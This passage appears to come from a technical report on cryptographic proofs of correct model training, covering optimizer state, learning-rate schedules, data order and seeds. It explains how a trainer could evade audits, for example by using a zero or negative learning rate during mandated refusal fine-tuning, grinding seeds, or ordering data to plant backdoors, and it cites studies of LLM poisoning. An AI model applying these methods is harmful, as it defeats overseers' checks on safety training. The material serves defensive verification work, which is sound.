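Two 2026 studies measured the effect of repeatedly resetting the moments. Mitra zeroed AdamW's state at every interruption and then warmed up the learning rate. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained a 100-million-weight language model and reset both moments at fixed intervals while storing them at different precisions. The table shows the results of both studies, converted to percentage changes in perplexity.

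| Experiment | Resets | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---:|
| Mitra, GPT-2-style fine-tune | At frequent, short interruptions | +3.0% |
| Mitra, same model | At long interruptions | +1.3% |
| Topollai and Choromanska, 32-bit moments | Every 1,000 steps | +0.6% |
| Topollai and Choromanska, 16-bit moments | Every 1,000 steps | −2.3% |
| Topollai and Choromanska, 8-bit moments | Every 300 steps | −3.3% |
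| Topollai and Choromanska, 4-bit moments | Every 200 steps | −3.2% |

With 32-bit moments, resetting every 1,000 steps hurt training only slightly. Mitra measured more harm, but his figures include the effect of repeatedly lowering the learning rate for the warm-ups. He also tried keeping a shrunken copy of m instead of zeroing it. For short interruptions, this recovered about a fifth of the loss on average, but one of the five seeds did worse. Keeping a copy would also make a commitment necessary again, since the trainer could otherwise invent the copy.

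The improvements at lower precision are measured against a run that rounding had already made worse. Rounding wipes out small changes to a low-precision v, as it does with 16-bit weights. Topollai and Choromanska calculate that about 95% of the updates to a 16-bit v have no effect once v has reached its usual size. After a reset, v is small and the gaps between storable numbers are smaller too, so v can respond to new gradients again.

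Other evidence is mixed. *MISA* (2025) tested a method that trains a few parts of a model at a time and clears their moments when it switches to others. On a model with 8 billion weights, keeping the moments instead made no significant difference to fine-tuning and worsened perplexity in pretraining, a result the researchers could not explain well. But *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving the moments out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. That warning applies most clearly to restarts without a warm-up.

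Results from small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes training a model of 120 billion weights through small added matrices called adapters. Periodically merging the adapters into the main weights and then resetting the adapters had worked in models under 1 billion weights, but training diverged at 120 billion and Shravan abandoned the procedure. The merging may have caused the divergence, so this is not clear evidence against resetting moments alone, but it is a reason to test planned resets at close to full size.

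For most runs, it is sensible to carry moments across boundaries within a stage and reset them between stages. Boundaries within a stage often exist only for the prover's or auditor's convenience, so they shouldn't change the model. Between stages, the data and learning rate usually change anyway, and the company running the next stage may have received only the weights.

### Using an optimizer with less state

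An optimizer that keeps fewer running values has less state to commit. *AdamS* (2025) describes an optimizer that uses the momentum in place of a separate v, so it stores half as much state as AdamW. For 7 billion weights, the moments would shrink from 56 GB to 28 GB. Muon, another recent optimizer, also keeps one running value for each weight in the matrices it trains, though developers usually use AdamW for the rest of the model.

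Zhao and colleagues tested switching between AdamW and Muon partway through training on models with 1.2 billion weights. In continued pretraining, models did better with their original optimizer when every run used the same learning rate, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimizers. Switching also did little harm to fine-tuning scores, although models that kept the same optimizer forgot less of their earlier training.

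Training fewer weights also shrinks the optimizer state. In Shravan's model, the adapters have 2.26 billion weights and the experts they modify have more than 100 billion, so training the adapters instead reduced the optimizer state for that part of the model by a factor of about 45. Only an optimizer with no state, such as SGD without momentum, removes the moments, and developers rarely use it for large language models because Adam trains them better. If an optimizer keeps even one running value, the boundary still has to fix it, as the momentum example showed.

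### Encoding moments spread across many processors

Large runs often shard the optimizer state, so each GPU stores only a slice of m and v. The slices depend on the number of GPUs and how the program divides the model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run that sharded its optimizer state and used one parallel layout for every stage except the long-context phase. Such a change of layout can move every slice border without changing any value in m or v.

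Suppose a tensor has ten moment values. Four GPUs might hold three, three, three and one, with two zeros added to fill the last slice. Three GPUs might hold four, four and two, again with two zeros. The ten values are the same in both layouts, but the hashes of the saved files will differ. If verifiers get used to excusing such mismatches, a trainer can replace the moments and attribute the mismatch to the layout.

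Encoding two different states as the same bytes is a more serious fault than encoding one state in different ways. If the hashed bytes don't include the tensor names, for example, a trainer can swap the moments of two layers with the same shape and still match the commitment. The encoding therefore has to give each state a single byte string that no other state shares.

One suitable rule lists the tensors in a declared order and gives each one's name, shape and number format, followed by its values in a fixed order without padding. The program divides each tensor into chunks of, say, a million values and uses the chunk hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. Since the chunks do not depend on how the tensors are sliced across GPUs, the GPUs can hash most of them in parallel and exchange data only for chunks that cross a slice border. At this chunk size, the moments of a model with 7 billion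 weights would need about 14,000 chunks.

The hash should cover the exact numbers that the next step will read. If training uses floating-point numbers but the proof uses scaled integers, the conversion rounds the values. The next segment of the proof must then start from the integers the last segment ended with, because converting the GPU's copy again could give slightly different integers.

Some changes that look like reformatting also alter training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) examines edits that rescale a model's weights without changing its output. If an edit doubles a weight, that weight's gradient halves, so the program must divide m by two and v by four. Even with the moments converted, the edited model finished with a perplexity 0.058 higher than the unedited one, because both used the same learning rate. Such an edit therefore needs its own declared and proved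 step at the boundary.

### Encoding 8-bit moments

Storing moments in 8 bits reduces the 56 GB to about 14 GB. The program stores each value as a small code and keeps a scale that converts codes into ordinary numbers. At each step, it converts the moments to 32 bits, updates them, and rounds them back to codes. In their experiments, Topollai and Choromanska used one scale per tensor for 8-bit moments and one for each block of 128 values for 4-bit moments.

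The record should include the scales as well as the codes. In a simple format that multiplies the code by the scale, code 100 with a scale of 0.01 and code 50 with a scale of 0.02 both mean 1.00. If the next step adds 0.006, the result of 1.006 rounds to 1.01 with the finer scale and to 1.00 with the coarser one. A commitment to the converted value alone would let the trainer choose between these two continuations.

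If each GPU cuts its own slice of a tensor into blocks of 128 values, a new sharding layout will change which values share a block. The largest value in a block usually sets its scale, so the scales change and the program rounds the moments differently. Defining the blocks on the whole tensor prevents this. The record must also include the rounding rule. Programs that use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with the nearer value more likely, also need a committed seed.

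Low precision also undermines the plausibility test. In the 8-bit format that Topollai and Choromanska used, v can stay at the same stored value while every gradient is 7.9 times √v. If the program keeps m at higher precision, m will rise towards 7.9 times √v, and the test, with its limit of 7.3, would then reject an honest run.

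## Committing the step count and the learning-rate schedule

The learning rate multiplies the whole update, so fixing the moments at a boundary doesn't fix the size of the next update. The prover and verifier also need to agree on the learning-rate schedule before training, and each boundary record needs to include the step count that the schedule takes as input.

### Why the schedule needs a horizon

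Many language models train on a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual formula:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

The rate rises from zero to its peak, η_max, over T_w warm-up steps, then falls to η_min, which is often zero. T is the horizon, the total number of steps. With a short warm-up and a minimum of zero, the rate at step 50,000 is 0.50 of the peak if the trainer declared 100,000 steps and 0.85 if it declared 200,000.

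A trainer who can pick a new horizon for each segment can end one segment at 0.50 of the peak learning rate and start the next at 0.85. At step 50,000, the trainer can get any rate from zero to almost the peak, since a horizon of 50,000 gives zero and a very long horizon gives nearly the full peak. A claim that every segment used "a cosine schedule with a peak of 0.0003" therefore rules out very little.

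Reporting a list of learning rates after training is also not enough. The list shows which rates the trainer used, but the trainer may have chosen each one after seeing the results of the previous steps. A complete list published before training is acceptable because it defines the rate as a function of the step count.

Developers sometimes extend a run, and under a cosine schedule this changes every remaining learning rate. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese–English models, gives this as a reason for choosing a schedule with a long constant phase. The step totals in the settings files for that phase were only upper limits. This has no effect while the rate is constant, but under a cosine schedule it would change the rate at almost every step.

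### Global, stage and optimizer counts

The global step count runs from the start of training and never resets. A stage count restarts at zero with each stage, and the stage's schedule usually uses this count. The 8-billion-weight model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* trained for 3,000,000 steps in its first stage and 500,000 in its second. With a 2,000-step warm-up, global step 3,000,100 is 100 steps into the second stage, so the learning rate should be 5% of the peak. A program that gave the schedule the global count would skip the warm-up.

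The record can store the global count and the global step at which the stage began, since subtracting the second from the first gives the stage count. Adam's counter t needs a separate entry because it restarts only when the declared rules require it, usually when the moments are reset to zero.

The declaration must also state whether the schedule counts tokens or steps. The second phase of that model used batches four times as large, so its 4.2 trillion tokens took 500,000 steps instead of 2,000,000, and the two kinds of schedule would give different learning rates there. The rules must also specify whether the schedule advances when the loss scaler skips an update, and whether the first warm-up step has a rate of zero or 1/2,000 of the peak. These differences barely affect the model, but they are enough to make an exact replay fail.

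### When Adam's counter and moments disagree

As noted above, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, zeroing the moments but keeping a large counter makes Adam's first update about 3.16 times the learning rate. Keeping the moments but setting the counter to one shrinks that update to about 0.32 of its proper size. Both errors also affect later steps. With a steady gradient g, k steps after a restart that zeroes only the moments, m is (1 − β₁ᵏ)g and v is (1 − β₂ᵏ)g², so each weight moves by this multiple of the learning rate:

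(1 − β₁ᵏ) / √(1 − β₂ᵏ)

If a restart resets only the step counter, Adam corrects moments that need no correction, which multiplies the update by the inverse of this expression.

The table shows the size of the update relative to one with matching moments and counter, for a steady gradient.

| Steps since restart | Moments zeroed, β₂ = 0.999 | Counter reset, β₂ = 0.999 | Moments zeroed, β₂ = 0.95 | Counter reset, β₂ = 0.95 |
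|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 6.53 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With β₂ = 0.999, both errors grow for about a dozen steps and are still visible after a thousand. With β₂ = 0.95, the value in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the first-step errors have the opposite sign and mostly disappear within ten steps. With zeroed moments, a steady gradient gives the largest updates. Gradients that vary in sign give smaller ones, though still much larger than usual when β₂ is 0.999.

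*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a method that regularly removes some of a model's weights and activates others. The newly active weights had zero moments, but Adam used the global step count for them. In a model with 240 million weights, the loss jumped after each change. Removing weights without activating new ones caused no jump, and keeping the old moments for the activated weights reduced or eliminated the jump. The jumps were larger in larger models. Xiao and colleagues fixed the problem by giving each newly active weight its own counter and a ten-step warm-up. In a run that uses this method, those counters belong in the training state.

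A mismatch can also be deliberate. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, the training target sometimes changes abruptly. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, keep Adam's moments at each change and reset only the counter. On a set of Atari games, agents trained this way scored 65.7% of human performance, against 28.8% with ordinary Adam and 23.5% when both the moments and the counter were reset. A verifier therefore has to compare the counter with the declared rule rather than treat every mismatch as an error.

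Ellis and colleagues note that resetting the step counter works like a learning-rate schedule. A dishonest trainer could use a reset as a hidden schedule. With the common decay rates, resetting the counter at a boundary shrinks roughly the next thousand updates, even though every reported learning rate matches the declared schedule.

### What a free learning rate allows

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to fine-tune a model on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and the developer uses the right data but sets the learning rate to zero. In AdamW the learning rate multiplies both the gradient term and the weight decay, so the weights don't change. Every step still applies the update rule correctly, so a proof that doesn't constrain the learning rate will pass.

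A verifier might notice that the weights' hash has not changed. To avoid detection, the developer could use a thousandth of the declared learning rate, which changes the hash but barely changes the model. A rule against very small rates would reject honest runs, because many schedules start or end at zero.

A negative rate would be worse because it would reverse each update, so training on examples of refusal would make the model less likely to refuse. The developer could use a negative rate if the proof's number format is signed and nothing limits the rate.

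A trainer can give chosen batches more influence by raising the learning rate for their steps. With plain SGD, quadrupling the rate for one batch quadruples the effect of its gradient. Adam spreads each gradient's effect over many steps, with a tenth of it in the gradient's own step when β₁ is 0.9, so quadrupling the rate for that step alone raises the batch's total effect by only 30%. But if the trainer quadruples the rate for 20 consecutive steps and v stays steady, the first of those batches has about 3.6 times its normal effect. Xia and colleagues included a fourfold rate at selected steps among the deviations in their audit tests.

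By combining high and low learning rates, a trainer can undermine a commitment to the dataset, because every declared example can appear in the proof while the trainer decides which ones matter. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) supports this concern in experiments on models of 610 million weights. The finished model retained data from some points in training better than from others, and high-quality data helped most when placed where retention was strongest. These placement tests covered several rate schedules. If the data order is fixed but the schedule is not, the trainer may be able to move the points of strongest retention to favoured data.

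Still, a trainer who can freely choose the learning rate has less control over the model than one who can freely choose the optimizer's moments. The learning rate is only one number per step, while the moments are two numbers for every weight, so choosing the rate isn't enough to turn a model into an arbitrary target in a single step.

### Schedules that react to results

A cosine schedule needs only its constants and the step count. Other schedules depend on how training is going, so their inputs become part of the state.

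A reduce-on-plateau rule might divide the learning rate by ten after five evaluations without improvement. Its state is the current rate, the best result so far and the number of evaluations since that result. Its input is the loss on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. If the prover only has to report that loss, it can cut the rate at any point by reporting five false flat results. The claim therefore has to cover the evaluation, including the validation examples and the code.

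Some reactive rules need less stored state. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) lowers the rate when the current training loss is high and raises it as training converges. The step function already computes that loss, so a rule that uses only the current batch's loss adds nothing to store. Loss scaling is also reactive, which is why its factor and counter are already in the inventory.

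People also change the rate by hand. The *MiniLingua* (2025) team, training a small model for European languages, held the rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps after the warm-up, then cut it to 0.0005 around step 46,000 of 715,000 because improvement had slowed. Such a decision can't be computed from the step count alone. The trainer can record the change by committing to the new schedule at a boundary, before the first step that uses it, and keeping the old schedule on record. Changes made after a crash need the same treatment. The resulting claim is weaker than one about a schedule fixed from the start, because the trainer could have tried several cuts privately and continued from the best.

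A learning-rate schedule that follows a fixed formula can still depend on a choice based on the run's results. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run's constant-rate phase and began lowering the rate from there. The decay followed a fixed formula and lasted about 20% of the number of steps taken to reach that checkpoint. To check such a rule, a verifier needs committed results for all the candidate checkpoints, as well as the starting step and length of the decay.

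### Warmup-stable-decay schedules and forks

That run used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training, then lowers it at the end. The developer does not have to choose the length of the constant phase in advance. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes periodically forking the main run of the 8-billion-weight model and lowering the rate to zero over 100,000 steps on each new branch, so that the main run could continue at the full rate. The branches ended at 1, 2 and 3 million steps, and the last one supplied the final checkpoint of the first phase.

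The rate k steps into a decay of D steps was:

η = η_max × (1 − √(k/D))

A quarter of the way through, the rate has already fallen to half its peak. To declare such a branch, the trainer commits to its starting boundary, its length D and this formula. Both continuations from that boundary are then legitimate, so the trainer has to name the branch that produced the released model when making a claim about it. As with resets, the trainer should declare the branches before training.

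The evidence on WSD suggests that the data mixture and the learning rate should be scheduled together. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), cosine and WSD schedules finished with similar losses and benchmark scores. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score with WSD but slightly lowered the score with cosine. The team suspects that the cosine rate was too low for the model to adapt, but had not yet tested this. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the best results came from starting the decay some time after the new data entered. A record should therefore bind the rate schedule and any change of data mixture to the same step count. Otherwise a trainer could shift one relative to the other and get a different model from the same declared data and rate schedule.

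Some developers leave out the learning-rate decay. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and found that a constant learning rate gave better results after fine-tuning, even where decay gave a better model before fine-tuning. *WSM* (2025) replaces the decay with an average of several checkpoints. That average needs its own proof, as do the averaged checkpoints of K2-Horizon.

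### Re-warming at the start of a stage

A stage that follows a decay often begins by raising the learning rate again, which developers call re-warming. The second phase of the 8-billion-weight model above started from a checkpoint where the rate had fallen to zero, and the recipe's 2,000-step warm-up raised it back to a peak of 0.0003. The boundary declaration needs to include the new peak, the length and shape of the warm-up, the stage's starting step and the treatment of Adam's moments and counter.

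Re-warming is not always necessary. The decay runs in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* resumed without a warm-up, since they began at the learning rate the previous phase used. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a model with 150 million weights stayed stable when training resumed at a higher rate with its old optimizer state and no warm-up. But that method fixes the lengths of the weight vectors, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

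The new peak also affects how much the model forgets. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes models with 6 million weights that learned English and then Spanish. Lowering the learning rate for Spanish preserved more of the English, with diminishing returns. These models are tiny, but the result shows why a customer who wants a fine-tune to preserve a base model's abilities would care about the declared peak.

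### Checking the rate inside a proof

Akgül and colleagues include the schedule in a manifest that the trainer commits to, and their proof circuit checks it against the manifest's hash. They also put each step's learning rate, step number and schedule identifier into a hash chain. The chain only fixes which rate the trainer used, so without the check against the schedule, a wrong rate would pass. In the replay system of Xia and colleagues, each record contains the step number and the reported rate, and the verifier compares that rate with the one it recomputes.

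A circuit can compute the rate from the step count. The count must match the boundary record at the start of the segment and increase by one at each step, apart from any declared exceptions. A linear warm-up needs little more than a multiplication and a comparison. A cosine or square root needs an approximation, and the declaration has to fix its rounding. The circuit computes the rate once per step, which takes very little work compared with computing gradients for millions of weights. Reactive schedules need their rates computed in the circuit, because nobody can list them in advance.

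For a schedule fixed in advance, the prover can instead look up the rate in a committed table. A table for all 3.5 million steps of the 8-billion-weight model would take 14 MB at four bytes per rate, and a Merkle proof of one entry would need 22 hashes. The verifier can rebuild the table from the formula and check its root. The circuit must use the proved step count as the index. Otherwise the prover could look up the final entry at every step and train with a rate of zero.

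The same table can hold 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, so the circuit doesn't have to compute powers. If Adam's counter restarts separately from the schedule, these values need their own table, indexed by that counter. When the starting step is public, the verifier can also calculate all the values for a segment and supply them as public inputs.

Rounding in the proof's number format can change the learning-rate schedule. Akgül and colleagues recommend 12 to 16 bits for the fractional part of the proof's numbers, and say that larger models may need 20. With 12 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. A circuit that stored the learning rate in this format would round 0.0003 to 0.00024 and anything below about 0.00012 to zero. In the square-root decay above, starting from a peak of 0.0003, the last 65% of the steps would leave the weights unchanged. The rate therefore needs its own, finer scale,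 and so does the product of the rate and the update, because rounding that product to zero would also leave the weights unchanged.

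## Committing data order and random seeds

Fixing the optimizer's moments and learning rate does not determine which examples go into the next batch. A commitment to the dataset limits the trainer to the listed examples, but the trainer can still choose which ones to use, when, and how often.

### Set, order and position

A boundary record has to fix the data set, its order, and the run's position in that order. The set is a list of examples, which a Merkle root can commit to. The order is a rule that maps each step number to a batch from that list. The position is how far through the order the run is when the segment ends.

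If a commitment leaves out each segment's starting position in the data order, a trainer can skip almost half of a dataset while still following the committed order. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 sequences and the batch size is 512, so a segment of 1,000 steps uses 512,000 sequences. If the trainer starts every segment at the beginning of the order, the model never sees the other 488,000 sequences.

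A trainer could also list the same example in the set fifty times. If the trainer salts each entry before hashing, the copies have different hashes, and a verifier who sees only the hashes can't spot them. A claim that every example had equal weight therefore needs a separate check for duplicates.

Liu and Sharma commit to the order by logging it. Each of their step records includes a cryptographic hash of the batch the trainer used and a faster rolling hash that lets a verifier search the log for any fragment of data. A log works with any data loader, and a verifier can use it to determine whether a run used a particular example. But the trainer may have picked each batch just before logging it. If the trainer could benefit from choosing the order, the verifier needs a rule that fixed the order in advance.

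### A permutation that anyone can recompute

The simplest such rule is a seeded permutation. The trainer numbers the sequences from 0 to 999,999 in the order of the Merkle tree's entries. For each pass through the data, the program hashes the run's seed together with the pass number to get a key. A shuffling algorithm uses this key to produce a permutation π of these numbers. The sequence at offset j of the pass is number π(j).

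To find the batch for any step, a verifier multiplies the number of completed steps by 512 and divides by 1,000,000. The quotient is the number of finished passes, and the remainder is the offset where the next batch begins.

Programs usually build π with the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which goes through the list from the last place to the second and swaps each entry with one at a random place no later than its own. The shuffle produces the order for the whole pass at once and takes 4 MB of memory at four bytes per number. A keyed permutation can instead compute π(j) for a single j. It works like a small cipher on 20-bit numbers, of which there are 1,048,576, and scrambles the result again if it is above 999,999, which happens about 5% of the time.

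If the seed is public, the verifier can compute the 512 sequence numbers for each batch outside the proof and supply them as public inputs. The circuit then only has to check 512 Merkle paths of 20 hashes each. If the seed is private, the circuit must also compute the permutation, and a keyed permutation lets it do so without shuffling the whole list.

The rule for turning random values into sequence numbers also needs checking. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a paper on proving that a trainer has removed data from a model, gives the formula r mod (|D| − 1), where r is a random value and |D| is the number of examples. This formula has only |D| − 1 possible results, so one example could never enter a batch.

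### Leftovers at the end of a pass

A million is not a multiple of 512. After 1,953 full batches, 64 sequences remain, and programs differ in what they do with them.

| Rule for the last 64 sequences | Steps in five passes | Offset in the sixth pass after 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry them into the next pass | 9,765.625 | 120,000 |
| Drop them | 9,765 | 120,320 |
| Use them as a short batch | 9,770 | 117,760 |

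If sequences left over at the end of a pass carry over to the next, 10,000 steps use 5,120,000 sequences, which is five passes plus 120,000 sequences. If the program drops them, five passes end at step 9,765, and the remaining 235 steps use 120,320 sequences. Two honest trainers using different rules would therefore build different batches from the same seed and step count. The next batches under the two rules share only 192 of their 512 sequences. The trainer has to commit to one rule before training; otherwise it can pick whichever next batch it prefers at each boundary.

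The rules also affect the claim about the set. If the program drops the leftover sequences, no pass covers every sequence, and if it also reuses one permutation, every pass leaves out the same 64. If it carries them over, one batch contains 64 sequences from one pass and 448 from the next, so the same sequence can appear in it twice. Neither rule harms training much, but when a sequence does repeat within a batch, a proof that every batch contains distinct sequences fails even though the run was honest.

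### Shuffle buffers

The state of a streaming loader with a shuffle buffer cannot be calculated from the step number alone, because the buffer's contents depend on every earlier draw. The record needs the list of buffered sequence numbers, the reader's position in the file and the random generator's state. At four bytes per sequence number, the list takes 40 KB for 10,000 sequences. A verifier could rebuild this state by rerunning the loader from the start of the pass, but only if the data always arrives in the same order, which a loader reading several network streams at once may not guarantee.

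The buffer also shuffles only locally. A sequence cannot leave the buffer before the reader has loaded it, so sequence 900,000 in the file cannot enter a batch until about 890,000 others have, which is around step 1,738 of the 1,953 in a pass. Whoever writes the file therefore decides roughly when the model sees each sequence, whatever the seed. The trainer can avoid this by permuting the file with a committed seed before streaming it, so that the loader can read it in order without a buffer.

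### Mixtures, packing and worker counts

Many runs mix several sources in set proportions. If the declared mixture is 70% web text, 20% code and 10% mathematics, a batch of 512 should hold 358.4, 102.4 and 51.2 sequences respectively. Rounding all three down gives 511, so the rule has to say which source supplies the last sequence. If mathematics always gets 51, the run uses 2,000 fewer mathematics sequences than declared over 10,000 steps.

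Some loaders instead draw each sequence's source at random. By step 10,000, the run has used about 512,000 mathematics sequences, give or take several hundred, so the record has to store a count for each source, or the verifier has to repeat all 5.12 million draws. Sources of different sizes also finish their passes at different times. If the mathematics source holds only 50,000 sequences, the run is in its eleventh pass through it at step 10,000, so each source needs its own permutation and pass count. The sampling weights also need a commitment, because a trainer who can change them can keep a required source in the set and almost never use it.

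Packing also affects the position. If the trainer packs documents into sequences before shuffling, the packed sequences can be the Merkle tree's entries, and the position is a whole number of sequences. If the loader shuffles documents and packs them during training, the position is a document and an offset inside it, which depend on the lengths of all earlier documents. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, step 10,000 begins after about 21 billion tokens. A verifier can find the document at that point without repeating the packing if the trainer also commits to a running total of document lengths in the shuffled order. Those lengths depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the record must also fix the tokenizer's version.

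Changing the number of workers, the processes that share the loading, can alter the data order even if the seed stays the same. In some programs each worker shuffles its own part of the data, so going from 64 workers to 128 changes every batch. Defining the order for the whole batch and letting the workers divide it is safer. With 64 workers, each takes eight of the 512 sequences, and with 128 each takes four. Even then, some samplers repeat a few examples so that every worker gets the same number. A million sequences divide evenly among 64 workers, but with 128 such a sampler would add 64 repeats to each pass. The record should fix the rule for repeating examples for the whole dataset, independently of the number of workers.

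### What order alone can do

Data order can change the final weights even when every example appears once. For example, a model with one weight, initially W = 1, trains by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is W on batch A and 3(W − 1) on batch B. If the model trains on A first, W moves to 0.9, and B then moves it to 0.93. If it trains on B first, W stays at 1, and A then moves it to 0.9.

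In general, taking A and then B from a starting weight W gives, to second order:

W − η(g_A + g_B) + η²h_B g_A

Here g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weight, and h_B is the rate at which batch B's gradient changes with the weight. Only the last term depends on the order. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate η, so a rate of 0.01 would reduce the difference in the example from 0.03 to 0.0003. But a full pass contains one such term for every pair of batches, and an attacker can arrange the order so that many of them shift the weight in the same direction.

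Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested what an attacker could do by controlling only the batching. Their attacker watched the data during the first epoch and trained a small substitute model on it. In later epochs, the attacker ranked the data by the substitute's loss and supplied it in one of four orders, such as lowest loss first. One version of the attack reordered whole batches without changing their contents, and another regrouped individual examples into new batches, still using each one once. The table gives the test accuracy across the four orders for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for a dataset of news articles.

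| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches moved | Examples regrouped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures come from each run's best epoch. When the attacker regrouped examples, that was the first epoch, before the attack began. Afterwards, the models did little better than guessing on the image datasets. The effect of reordering whole batches depended heavily on the set-up. In the runs above, the attacker kept reordering the same batches, drawn in the first epoch. When the attacker received newly drawn batches every epoch, reordering them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points, while regrouping examples still ruined it. The CIFAR-10 models also trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the common default, which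 may have made them easier to disrupt.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen pattern, using only unaltered images. An update depends on the sum of the gradients in a batch, so the attacker looked for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying the pattern. With batches of 32 and an attacker who had access to the model, the trained model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test images carrying a flag-like pattern, compared with about 11% after normal training. Without that access, the figure was 56%, and a less conspicuous pattern was much less effective. The attack picks favourable images and can repeat some and omit others, so a committed permutation that uses every example once per pass rules it out in the form they tested.

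Later work found subtler effects of data order. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks 50 times under each of several conditions and compared their error rates for different groups of people. The gaps between groups varied widely from run to run when the data order changed, and much less when only the starting weights did. The most recent updates had the most influence, and a specially built order for a single epoch could raise or lower accuracy for one group with little effect on overall performance. A trainer could therefore train honestly for most of a run and manipulate the data order only in the last epoch before an evaluation.

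However, favoured data does not always have the most influence at the end of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models on a mixture of clean examples and poisoned ones, which teach a hidden behaviour. Twenty poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work when they came at the beginning but not at the end, which surprised the researchers. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout.

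Order has much less effect when the attacker controls only a few positions in it. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set to the front. They chose each image by trying thousands of candidates, about 495,000 trials in all. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. Some of this difference may be chance, because they ran each condition once and moving 20 images lowered accuracy more than moving 50.

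Choi and colleagues warn that a prover can reorder examples so that the updates lead towards weights it already has. In a chain of segments, letting the trainer choose the order could therefore help it construct a false history for a model it trained some other way.

### Grinding for a favourable seed

A committed permutation rules out hand-built orders, but a trainer who picks the seed can try many, keep one that gives a favorable order, and still produce a valid proof. Cryptographers call this grinding. Suppose the trainer wants three particular sequences to fall in the last hundredth of the final pass. The chance for one seed is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the trainer needs about a million trials on average. The chance of success is 63% within a million trials and 95% within three million. With a keyed permutation, the trainer only has to compute the positions of three sequences per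 trial, so the search takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

Grinding gives far less control than choosing the order freely. Each extra sequence in the example makes the search a hundred times longer, so placing ten of them would take 10²⁰ trials. A million trials provide about 20 bits of choice, while specifying a complete order for a million sequences takes about 18 million bits. The attacks on CIFAR-10 required sorting the dataset by loss, and no feasible search would find a seed that produces such an order.

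If the trainer instead cares about how the finished model behaves, each trial requires a training run. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues measured how much the seed matters for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts cases into two classes. On each of five datasets, they trained one reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in their seeds. Between 1.5% and 13.5% of the reference model's confident predictions, those with a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55, changed class under at least one of the other seeds, though no single seed changed them all. A lender who wanted to refuse a particular applicant might therefore find a seed that did so, and still prove that it had trained the model correctly.

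Nobody has enough compute to train a large language model a thousand times just to pick a favorable seed. Repeating only the final segment, or a short fine-tune, takes much less. If the rules allow a new seed at each segment boundary, the trainer can try many seeds for the final segment alone.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something about the finished model instead of its training. For suitable losses with one best solution w*, the distance from w* to the trained weights w is at most the length of the gradient at w divided by λ, the strength of a penalty on large weights. A small enough gradient therefore shows that the model is close to the best one, whatever seed the trainer used. When they sampled models within 0.01 of the optimum, none changed a confident prediction. But the method requires a convex loss, which has no separate local minima where training could settle.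 The losses of large neural networks trained in the usual way aren't convex, so proofs of their training still need a seed that the trainer didn't choose.

### Where the seed should come from

Publishing the seed before the data is collected can give the trainer complete control over the data order. Once the trainer knows the permutation, it can arrange the dataset file so that each example lands where it wants. Sorting the file by hash would prevent this, but the trainer could still change an example's hash, and so its place, by altering a space or a comma. The data commitment therefore has to come before the seed, or the seed has to depend on it.

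Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data. The prover hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number it chooses and hashes the result. That seed determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, so the prover can't design an example to suit the weights it expects to have at a particular step. A verifier can recompute the seed from the example hashes and the chosen number without seeing the data.

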